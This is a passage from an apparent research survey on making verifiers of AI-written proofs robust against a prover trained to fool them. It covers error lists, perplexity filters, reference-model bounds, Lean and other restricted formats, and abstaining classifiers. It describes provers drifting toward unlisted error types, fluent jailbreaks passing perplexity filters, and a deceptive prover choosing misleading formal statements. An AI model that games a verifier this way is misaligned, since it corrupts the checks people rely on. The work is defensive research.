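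The rule also fails when new kinds of error cannot be recorded. Wang and colleagues froze the list before sorting 3,384 defects, so each defect had to go into an existing entry. No subcategory occurs exactly once among these defects, which makes the Good–Turing estimate zero. The entries labelled "other" received only 35 defects, about 1%, though the sorters may have put some unfamiliar errors under familiar names.

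Errors that nobody notices never enter the sample. Wang and colleagues compared models' findings with the human verdicts on each step in Hard2Verify. Five small and medium-sized open models, reading independently, each flagged between 34.5% and 50.3% of the wrong steps. Together they flagged 78.5%, so the other 21.5% were missed by all five. If those errors are of unusual kinds, an auditor relying on these models would underestimate how much the list leaves out.

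Most importantly, the rule assumes that future errors come from the same source as the sample. Changing the prover is enough to break this assumption. In AdvancedMathBench, reasoning errors made up 27.7% of GPT-5.5's failures and 45.8% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's. Training against the verifier also changes a prover's mix of errors.

Suppose 6% of a prover's wrong arguments contain only errors of unlisted types. The verifier accepts 80% of these and 5% of the other wrong arguments. In each round of training, the prover learns to produce the two kinds in proportion to how many of each the verifier accepted in the previous round.

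| | Wrong arguments from unseen classes | Wrong arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 9.5% |
| After one round | 51% | 43% |
| After two rounds | 94% | 76% |

Real training moves in smaller steps, but in this example it would move in the same direction. The 6% estimate was correct for the untrained prover, but after two rounds it is off by a factor of more than fifteen. A prover that searches for unseen classes could make the estimate this inaccurate even faster.

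### What a list is good for

Lists are still useful. When a verifier grades work by people or models that were not trained against it, each type of error occurs about as often as it did in the sample, and missing a few per cent of errors may be acceptable. Even when a prover is trained against the verifier, a list removes the errors that are easiest to find. Whether the prover then finds others depends on how often it already produces them by chance.

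Lists also show builders what to fix. An overall accuracy of 80% gives little guidance, whereas the figures from AdvancedMathBench point to unjustified inferences and incomplete arguments. Descriptions of particular errors can help the prover too. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron 3 Super retry 877 contest solutions in which their panel had found defects. The model got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. General warnings seem to help less, since *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* reports that asking models to reflect on specific failure modes did not solve their problems with proofs.

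A fixed list also lets researchers measure progress by comparing verifiers on the same types of error, and lets others try to refute the results. For example, one experiment could overturn the claim "This verifier rejects at least 95% of circular arguments by these five provers." If a verifier is used in training, researchers should repeat the experiment on accepted arguments from the trained prover and let people add new types of error. If the share of errors that fit no existing type has risen since training began, the old detection rates no longer describe the prover's errors.

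## Does requiring fluent, natural text limit the adversary enough?

A list of error types limits the adversary by describing wrong arguments. Another approach allows only text that a person or a language model might plausibly have written. It doesn't require describing the wrong arguments, because a language model can measure how plausible a text is as a piece of writing.

### Perplexity as a boundary

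A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08. Their product is 0.008, or 1/125, and the perplexity is the cube root of 125, which is 5. On average, the text is as hard to predict as if each token were picked from five equally likely options. If the third token had probability 0.00001 instead, the product would be one in a million and the perplexity would be 100.

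A threshold on perplexity limits how many texts the adversary can use. A text of T tokens with perplexity at most K has probability at least 1/Kᵀ. The probabilities of all texts of that length add up to at most 1, so no more than Kᵀ of them can pass. If K = 20, at most about 10¹³⁰¹ of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts with 1,000 tokens pass, and anyone with the language model can check whether a given text passes. But unlike the pictures in a small ball, the texts that pass don't all share a label, so the threshold helps only if it excludes the wrong arguments that would fool the verifier.

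### From gibberish to fluent attacks

Researchers first tried such thresholds against jailbreaks. A leading automated attack of 2023 appended 20 optimizer-chosen tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set a threshold just high enough to let through a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. That threshold stopped at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models.

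Jain and colleagues also applied a perplexity threshold to every window of ten tokens, because an average over a long text can hide a short strange passage. If a 1,000-token proof has perplexity 5, replacing ten of its tokens with gibberish of perplexity 10,000 raises the perplexity of the whole proof only to about 5.4. When they made the optimizer also aim for low perplexity, the windowed filter still caught most attacks, and pushing perplexity lower made the attack useless. They cautioned that better optimizers might change this. The filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, on average.

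Attackers can meet a fluency requirement by writing readable text from the start. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against fluent jailbreaks, found that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

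### How probable are wrong arguments?

A single wrong step barely affects the perplexity of a proof. Suppose Euclid's proof is 100 tokens long and has perplexity 3, and a model gives the plus sign in the first line probability 0.9 and the minus sign 0.02. If the other probabilities stay the same, the incorrect proof with the minus sign has perplexity 3.12. A threshold between 3 and 3.12 would separate these two texts but also reject many correct proofs with slightly less predictable wording.

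The wrong word can even be the more probable one. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which Claire, a football player, swaps positions with Alice, the right midfielder. The model writes that Claire is now left midfielder, having given "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222. Elsewhere in the same answer, the harmless word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, because "After" or "Now" would have worked as well.

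Wen and colleagues then tested whether improbable wording reveals errors in general. They took three models' mathematics solutions that contained a wrong step and ranked the steps of each solution by average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity. The first wrong step was among the top 10% in only 10% to 16% of cases, about as often as in a random ranking. Their own method slightly alters the numbers that represent the earlier tokens and looks for words whose probability drops. It succeeded in only 34% to 45% of cases.

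Comparisons of whole answers give similar results. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) used perplexity to predict errors in automated reasoning tasks and reported AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer is scored as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Some of the apparent signal may come from differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. If every answer to the easy question scores 1 and every answer to the hard one scores 0, the AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, even though the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on either question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* to distinguish identifying questions a model will get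 right from picking out right answers to the same question. They tested four measures closely related to perplexity on five models, and found all four better at the first task than the second. For one model, all four were close to chance at the second. A prover chooses among arguments for the same problem, so only the second ability helps a verifier.

Training can reverse the link between low perplexity and correctness. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO, a common training method that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. As accuracy rose, right answers became less likely to have lower perplexity than wrong ones, and wrong answers often ended up with the lower perplexity. The researchers explain that the reward depends only on correctness, not on the model's certainty. Training makes the model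 more certain of everything it writes, so the perplexity of right and wrong answers falls together.

### Unusual but correct proofs

A strict threshold also rejects good arguments. The Gemini report warns that mathematics, code and web addresses tend to have high perplexity, so a threshold chosen for ordinary prose may raise false alarms on them. Original proofs are at particular risk. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) measures how far a formal proof is from trivial using a similar quantity, computed over proof steps instead of tokens. A high value can mean that the proof contains an idea that was hard to guess.

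Other researchers have treated high perplexity as a fault. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) favoured reasoning steps with lower perplexity. Wang, Lou and colleagues left correct answers out of training if their perplexity was in about the top quarter of the original model's perplexities, calling them "likely lucky guesses". Losing some good examples may be acceptable in exchange for more stable training, but a verifier with the same rule would reject correct proofs for being unusual.

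Perplexity also depends on who wrote the text. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected high-school students' exam solutions and had language models solve the same problems. Measured with Qwen3-8B, steps in the parts that lost marks had an average perplexity of about 90 for students and 17 for models. A threshold of 50 would therefore tend to exclude the students' errors and admit the models'. Rewriting the students' steps in textbook style raised their average to about 261, although most readers would call the new version more polished. InternLM3-8B gave averages of 11 for students and 6 for models, so a threshold is meaningful only for the model used to measure perplexity.

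### Do realistic provers write naturally?

Supporters of a naturalness limit can argue that the provers we need to worry about are language models, which write fluently, so a verifier that fails only on gibberish may be good enough. Training sometimes pushes a model away from ordinary writing, as when answers to school word problems filled up with meaningless formatting, but a perplexity filter might catch that.

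Requiring fluent, natural text might also keep a verifier to the kind of text it judges best. When Mao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro mark the exam solutions, its mark was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the models'. They suggest this may be partly because the students' reasoning was less familiar to it. But the models' solutions weren't written to deceive the judge.

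The main objection is that fluent, natural writing already helps a prover get a wrong argument accepted, so requiring it hardly limits the prover. For example, the two proofs about primes in an earlier section read equally naturally, but one relies on an unproved conjecture.

Fluency may even help the prover. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most model judges gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written them. Later results suggest that perplexity is only part of what sways judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own answers over others with similar perplexity.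 Even a modest preference for fluent text works against the verifier if fluent wrong arguments are as common as these measurements suggest.

The objection seems decisive against using a perplexity threshold as the only limit on the prover. Such a threshold excludes strings that no writer would produce, and it does little harm if it is set high enough to pass unusual proofs. But it still allows nearly every wrong argument that a careful human reader might also accept.

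### Staying close to a reference model

A stronger limit applies to the prover's behaviour as a whole. It caps how much more likely the prover can be to produce any given text than a reference model, such as the prover before training. The prover can still submit natural wrong arguments, but not much more often than the reference model does.

Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text. For a given problem, let B be the set of accepted errors, and let e be the probability that a draw from the reference model is in B. Two bounds follow:

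- **Best of n.** The prover draws n texts from the reference model and submits one of them. It can submit an accepted error only if at least one draw is in B. Each draw is in B with probability e, so the chance that any of them is can't exceed n · e.
- **Likelihood ratio.** The prover may write texts in any way, but its probability P(z) of producing a text z is never more than M times the reference model's probability P₀(z). Adding up over all z in B gives P(B) = Σ P(z) ≤ M · Σ P₀(z) = M · e.

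If e = 0.001, a prover that chooses among 64 draws gets an error accepted at most 6.4% of the time, even if it knows which texts will fool the verifier and picks one whenever it can. The second bound is 1% when M = 10, but rises to an uninformative 100% when M = 1,000.

Best-of-n is a special case of the second bound. It can choose only a text that is among its n draws, so it makes any text at most n times as likely as a single draw would. The general bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lead to the same limit.

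Neither bound needs a list of errors, but both need e to be small. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption for teachers who specify a reward. It argues that a teacher may forget to rule out some failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. For a verifier, experts can test the assumption by checking random draws from the reference model, although this estimates only the average of e over problems like those sampled. The assumption may well fail, since models not trained to deceive sometimes try to prove false statements, as in BrokenMath.

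### Why penalties on average divergence are weaker

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the penalty usually applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P(z)/P₀(z)) over the texts the prover writes. This average can be low even when the ratio P(z)/P₀(z) is enormous for some text. Suppose a prover copies the reference model 99% of the time, and otherwise submits the same wrong proof, which the reference model would write with probability 10⁻³⁰. Its KL divergence is only about 0.63, but M is 10²⁸.

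A limit on KL divergence, which is an average, protects much less than restricting the prover to best-of-n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.17 for n = 64. If e = 0.001, another prover could reach the same divergence by making every accepted error 558 times as likely and all other texts less likely. It would then submit accepted errors 56% of the time, compared with at most 6.4% for best-of-64.

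In training, the penalty is usually β times the KL divergence, subtracted from the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the ideal solution multiplies each text's probability by exp(reward/β), then scales the probabilities down to add up to 1. This makes no text more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, but that limit is about 72 billion when β = 0.04. Training may not reach the ideal solution, so even that limit isn't guaranteed. Some researchers also drop the penalty, as Wang and colleagues did in their GRPO runs because earlier work had found that it hindered training.

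Rewards without an upper limit can fail more severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if extreme overestimates of quality are common enough, a model can earn a very high reward with very little KL divergence and no real improvement. A bounded reward prevents this, so it can't happen with a verifier that only accepts or rejects, although the model can still earn reward for ordinary errors that the verifier accepts.

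A firm cap on M is also hard to combine with long arguments or much learning. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token proof 1% more likely, the whole proof becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The cap limits correct proofs in the same way as wrong ones. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, a prover with M = 64 will write one at most 64 times in a million. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the reference model can already solve the problem fairly often and the prover mainly has to choose among that model's attempts.

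## Can restricting the form of an argument remove kinds of error?

A prover that must write natural text, or text a reference model might produce, can still use ordinary prose, in which a false step looks much like a true one. A restricted format makes the prover set out each step so that a verifier can check it separately. If the format is strict enough, some kinds of wrong argument fail automatically, even if nobody has listed them.

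### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is one of the strictest formats in wide use. The user states a theorem and then writes commands called tactics, which do things like simplify an equation or split a problem into cases. The tactics build a complete record of the proof, which gives the rule or earlier theorem behind every inference. A small program called the kernel then checks this record and accepts the proof only if every inference follows a fixed set of rules and the result is exactly the stated theorem. Nobody has to trust the tactics, or a language model that writes them, because the kernel rejects any faulty record.

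The false proof that 2 = 1 divides both sides of an equation by a − b. In Lean, the theorem for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. The prover can't supply one here, because a = b makes a − b zero. Euclid's proof with the minus sign also fails because the prover can't prove a required condition.

An invented theorem fails because the library contains nothing by that name. A missing case leaves part of the goal unproved. A circular argument fails because a proof can use only theorems that the kernel has already accepted. The prover can't write "by a standard argument" without supplying the argument. For a fixed statement, no prover can get the kernel to accept an invalid proof, as long as the prover adds no assumptions and the kernel has no bugs.

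### What the kernel leaves unchecked

Most Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, but a prover can add others, such as Legendre's conjecture, and then use it to prove that some prime has a square root between k and k + 1. It can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning but still accept the file. Some tactics rely on compiled code that the kernel never examines. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes all three problems if somebody checks the list.

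A bug in the kernel could let through a false theorem. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect, and a second checker written by other people can verify the same proof, so a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both. These precautions matter more when a prover is trained with rewards for passing the kernel, because training would also reward it for any false proof that a bug let through.

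Neither precaution helps if the formal statement doesn't say what its author meant. In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number. Lean therefore defines 2 − 3 as 0. Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

```
theorem root_two : ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x^2 - 2*y^2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line appears to mean that there are positive whole numbers x and y with x² = 2y². That is impossible, because x/y would then equal the square root of 2, which is irrational. The second line proves the theorem by setting x and y to 1, which works because x² − 2y² is then 1 − 2, and this is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. If we replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, 1 − 2 is −1 and the theorem becomes false, so no proof of it can pass. Writing x^2 = 2*y^2 also avoids the problem.

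The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true of Lean's subtraction. The error is that the proved statement differs from the one requested, which also happens in some prose proofs. A deceptive prover that writes both the statement and the proof can look for such differences.

Some original statements also leave out assumptions. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated 200 problems from mathematical analysis, the field that studies limits and continuity, into Lean. One examination question asks for a proof that, in certain spaces, every point has a nearest point in a closed convex set C. This is false when C is empty. The Lean version adds the assumption that C isn't empty, which is surely what the examiner meant, but a word-for-word translation would have left it out.

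Checking that a formal statement is faithful is therefore an informal judgement, and has the same difficulties as informal arguments. But only the statement and its definitions need this check. A reader who trusts them can skip the proof, even if it is a thousand pages long, whereas a reader of a prose proof has to judge every line.

### How often does a translation miss the meaning?

There is no agreed figure for how often automatic translations of statements are unfaithful. Measuring it takes experts who can read both versions, and the result depends on the subject and the translator. Pu and colleagues cite two studies that found flawed or inexact statements in existing formal collections, but they give no rate. For their own collection, people wrote the translations with help from language models. Three other experts then translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics to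 look for dropped assumptions, and at least two of them had to approve it.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, provide some figures for the translation of steps. They used Lean to label steps in prose proofs, so that they could train a verifier without human labels:

1. A language model attempts a proof, writing each step both in prose and in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in.
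2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. It may repair the code once. If the whole proof passes Lean, this model checks that the prose says the same thing.

To test the labels, they had Claude Opus 5 look for errors in a sample of the prose proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, and the second model had already removed proofs whose prose and Lean code visibly disagreed. Claude found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. In many of these, the prose step was probably sound and only its Lean version had failed.

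Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the proofs whose first failure was in the Lean code. Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining classes of error. In this sample, Lean rejected sound prose far more often than it accepted unsound prose. But the audit relied on one language model, and the model that wrote the proofs was not trying to make the prose and Lean versions differ.

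The final collection has 10,634 proofs. A small model trained on it labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 new proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on human labels from an existing collection. It also did better on three of four outside tests, but on the fourth, which uses short solutions, it scored 74.9 and the model trained on human labels scored 83.0. When choosing among 16 proofs of Olympiad-level problems, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

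The trained verifier reads only prose, so Lean's guarantee doesn't apply to its verdicts. It is a learned verifier with better labels than most. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such verifiers to reward provers. That would subject the verifier to the kind of search that has exposed weaknesses in other verifiers. The researchers acknowledge that their wrong proofs, all Claude's own mistakes, may cover only a narrow range of errors.

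### Smaller formal languages

A formal language can be much simpler than Lean. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, models write and check proofs in a language whose rules fit in a short prompt. The program that checks the proofs overlooks small slips in notation and reports the first real error, so it doesn't reject a sound argument over a misplaced symbol.

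Models often wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when shown the same inference separately. This supports dividing arguments into steps, since a model may catch an error in isolation that it missed while writing the proof. But the simple language is limited to propositional logic, which combines whole sentences using words such as "and", "not" and "if". It can't express Euclid's proof, because that proof is about every finite list of primes.

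*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses formal checks to train models on logic puzzles. Suppose every manager and every engineer has access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access because he isn't a manager. The paper's method, Proof-R1, requires the model to give the conclusion of each step, the earlier facts it depends on, and the rule of logic it uses.

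A program called a solver looks for a situation in which those facts are true and the conclusion is false, and it accepts the step only if it can show that no such situation exists. If the model cites only the rule about managers and the fact that Alex isn't one, the step fails, because he may have access for another reason. Later steps then can't rely on its conclusion.

During training, a step earns 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step names the wrong rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Credit for a right final answer goes only to steps that the answer depends on. This discourages padding, although a valid step that the answer doesn't use can still earn credit for being valid. Zhang and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on three sets of puzzles with four different models.

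These puzzles come with their premises already written as formulas. For most real arguments, someone would have to translate the premises into formulas, and could introduce an error that the solver would never detect.

### Typed steps in ordinary language

Theoria, a system released in 2026, keeps the argument in ordinary language but restricts how it may develop. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, represent an argument as a series of states, each a list of what the prover has established and what remains to be found. Every move from one state to the next must have one of three justifications:

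- a citation of a theorem, definition or other known result;
- a computation;
- a fact stated directly in the problem.

A language model checks whether the justification for each move covers every change from the previous state, not whether the new state is true or plausible. If Δ is the set of changes and L is the set of changes the justification permits, the rule is Δ ⊆ L. Any premise the justification needs must already be in the previous state.

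Suppose Euclid's proof with the minus sign has reached a state that contains N = P − 1. The prover next adds "some prime q divides N", citing the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The theorem needs the premise N > 1, which isn't in the previous state. The prover has to add that premise in a separate move, but can't justify it, because it isn't true for every list of primes.

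Saldivar and Slivinski prove that a hidden premise always breaks the rules, either because it appears as a change without a justification or because it is missing from a state that needs it. But the proof assumes that the judge applies the rules correctly, and to notice that N > 1 is missing, the judge has to know what the theorem requires. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore distinguish errors that the format fails to expose from errors that it exposes but the judge overlooks, and the format can reduce only the first kind.

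In one test, GPT-5.5 with web search judged 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 subjects. Each proof contained one planted error. The model judged every proof twice, once step by step in Theoria's format and once as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
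| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The step-by-step judges caught 12 errors that the single judgement missed, and missed one that the single judgement caught. Saldivar and Slivinski report p = 0.0017 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives p = 0.0034, which is still strong evidence.

The whole advantage came from hidden premises and invented citations, where their theory predicted it. These made up 52 of the 95 errors, and each method caught 41 of the other 43. The overall advantage of 11.5 percentage points therefore depends on the chosen mix of errors. If only a tenth of the errors were hidden premises and none were invented citations, the same detection rates would give an advantage of about 3 points.

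The five categories are another list of error types, and nobody had trained a prover to fool Theoria's judges. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge this and describe errors that the format can't expose. The first state may misstate the problem, for example by replacing "at most" with "at least". A separate judge compares the first state with the problem, but may miss a subtle difference. A word's meaning may also shift gradually over several moves that each look acceptable. Training a prover against Theoria would reward it for making these kinds of error instead of ones the format exposes.

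### What a restricted format costs

A format strict enough to exclude wrong arguments usually excludes some correct ones. On 185 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, Theoria declined to certify 58 of the 155 correct answers that a model supplied. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it declined to certify 26 of 59 correct answers because the reasoning did not fit into steps the judges could check. It certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry.

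On the 185 questions, this strictness didn't make the certified answers more accurate than those selected by a simpler method. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Two models that rated each answer as a whole did about as well, with 97 and 98 matches among the 105 answers each rated highest. The format showed an advantage only when somebody had planted errors of the kinds it exposes. It also leaves a record of every step, so a person who disputes an answer can find the judgement that led to its certification.

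A format may lack the rules that an argument needs. Zhang and colleagues had to add rules for "every" and "some" before Proof-R1 could check valid arguments in one of their test collections. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that experimental science would need further types of justification, such as measurement and statistical inference. Somebody would then have to decide what a measurement justifies, which scientists often dispute. Many legal, historical and moral arguments have no accepted formal language. A verifier that required one would have to reject these arguments or rely on a translation that settled the disputed questions in advance.

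Formal proofs also take more work to write. When Pu and colleagues gave models up to eight attempts at each theorem in their collection, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved only 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones. The models most often failed by citing parts of Lean's library that don't exist or by leaving proofs unfinished. They did clearly better when they could answer in prose, so many of these failures came more from the format than from the mathematics.

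The effort needed to formalise a proof may be falling quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that an unreleased model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalisation and verification took another 17.

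### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 mathematical problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

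OpenAI released ten results in August, each with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Only about 42% of the main results in its October release have Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal version of that argument. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

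Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

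Another problem is that Lean code may not prove everything claimed in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code published alongside it and found that one lemma in the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. They conclude that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper, and so does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

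The theorem may still be true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem that differs from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code supports the conclusion, but the argument that people will read remains unchecked. On the strict reading of correctness, which requires every step to follow, a verifier that accepted the paper because of the code could be accepting a wrong argument for a true theorem.

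A Lean file may also prove something other than the main claim of the manuscript it accompanies. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) gives an example from the October release. One group of results concerns recovering an object's geometry from measurements on part of its boundary, but the Lean proof that OpenAI lists for the group concerns cases in which measurements fail to determine an object's electrical conductivity. OpenAI's notes describe what the file covers, but a reader who knew only that the group had a Lean proof could easily assume that it proved the main claim.

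Mathematicians can guard against this by writing the formal statement themselves. Cârstea and Oksanen published a Lean statement of a related theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* calls this statement the selected specification. When someone other than the prover writes the statement, the prover can't choose a convenient meaning for it, and readers can judge whether it is faithful before any proof exists.

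## Can a verifier that may abstain do without worst-case robustness?

Theoria declined to certify many correct answers because their reasoning didn't fit its format. A verifier without a fixed format can also abstain and pass the argument to a person or a model that uses more compute. It then doesn't have to give the right verdict on every text a prover can write. But it has to detect the texts it might misjudge, and it is useless if it abstains too often.

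Researchers call this selective classification, and C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. It returns h(x) if x is in S, and abstains otherwise. Most of the theory assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data, which rules out an adversary.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

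*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the learning algorithm, and may replace any test input with anything, so no perturbation set is needed. In return, the learner sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before choosing where to abstain.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. In the training data, the numbers labelled positive run from 42 to 57, and the nearest numbers labelled negative are 39 and 61. The interval must therefore begin between 39 and 42 and end between 57 and 61. A learner that abstains in those two gaps makes no errors, whatever numbers the adversary submits. It also abstains on few ordinary numbers, because none of the training numbers fell in the gaps.

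Now suppose all 10,000 training numbers are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between two neighbouring training numbers. The learner can't abstain in every gap, but it can count the test numbers in each one. If it abstains in every gap that holds more than 30 test numbers and answers "negative" elsewhere, it makes at most 30 errors, because the whole interval lies in a single gap. If nobody has tampered with the 10,000 test numbers, the chance that any gap holds more than 30 of them is below one in 100,000. If an adversary finds a number inside the interval and submits it a thousand times, the count in that gap exceeds 30 and the learner abstains there.

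A learner that fixes S before seeing the batch has no defence against this repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified example of each of eight letters, made 3,000 barely altered copies of each, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, then the leading selective classifier, had an error rate of 76.78% on this test set. A simple version of their method rejected mostly the adversarial copies.

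Their general algorithm, Rejectron, extends the idea to any class of classifiers:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that labels all the training data correctly.
2. Look for a rival in the class that also labels all the training data correctly but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever h and the rival disagree, then look for another rival among the inputs that remain.
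4. Stop when there are no more such rivals.

The true classifier belongs to the class and fits the training data, so it would count as a rival if it disagreed with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs. Therefore, when the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most that share. The algorithm also abstains on few ordinary inputs, because h and its rivals disagree only in regions without training data, where ordinary inputs rarely fall.

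The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. An interval can include or exclude each of two numbers independently, but it can't include 1 and 3 while excluding 2. With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors on the adversary's inputs and the share of abstentions on the original inputs are both at most

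√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 17%, which is too high for most purposes. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtained a better bound by combining errors and abstentions into one cost. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data, and abstains where this minimises the worst cost that any of them would imply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

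α · (share of test inputs replaced) + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

Take the same d, n and δ, and suppose an abstention incurs a loss of 0.2 and the adversary replaces 5% of the test inputs. The first term is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010. The second is (20 × 14.29 + 4.32)/10,000, or about 0.029. The bound is their sum, about 0.039, which equals the loss from getting 3.9% of the inputs wrong without ever abstaining. A learner that knew which inputs the adversary had replaced and abstained on exactly those would also incur the 0.010. Even if the adversary replaced every input, the bound would rise only to 0.229, slightly more than the loss of 0.2 from always abstaining.

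These results do not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which implies that a detector that may reject altered pictures is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. Tramèr's detector judges each picture separately and must not mislabel any picture within range, whereas the learners here judge a batch together, and their guarantees allow a small share of errors.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

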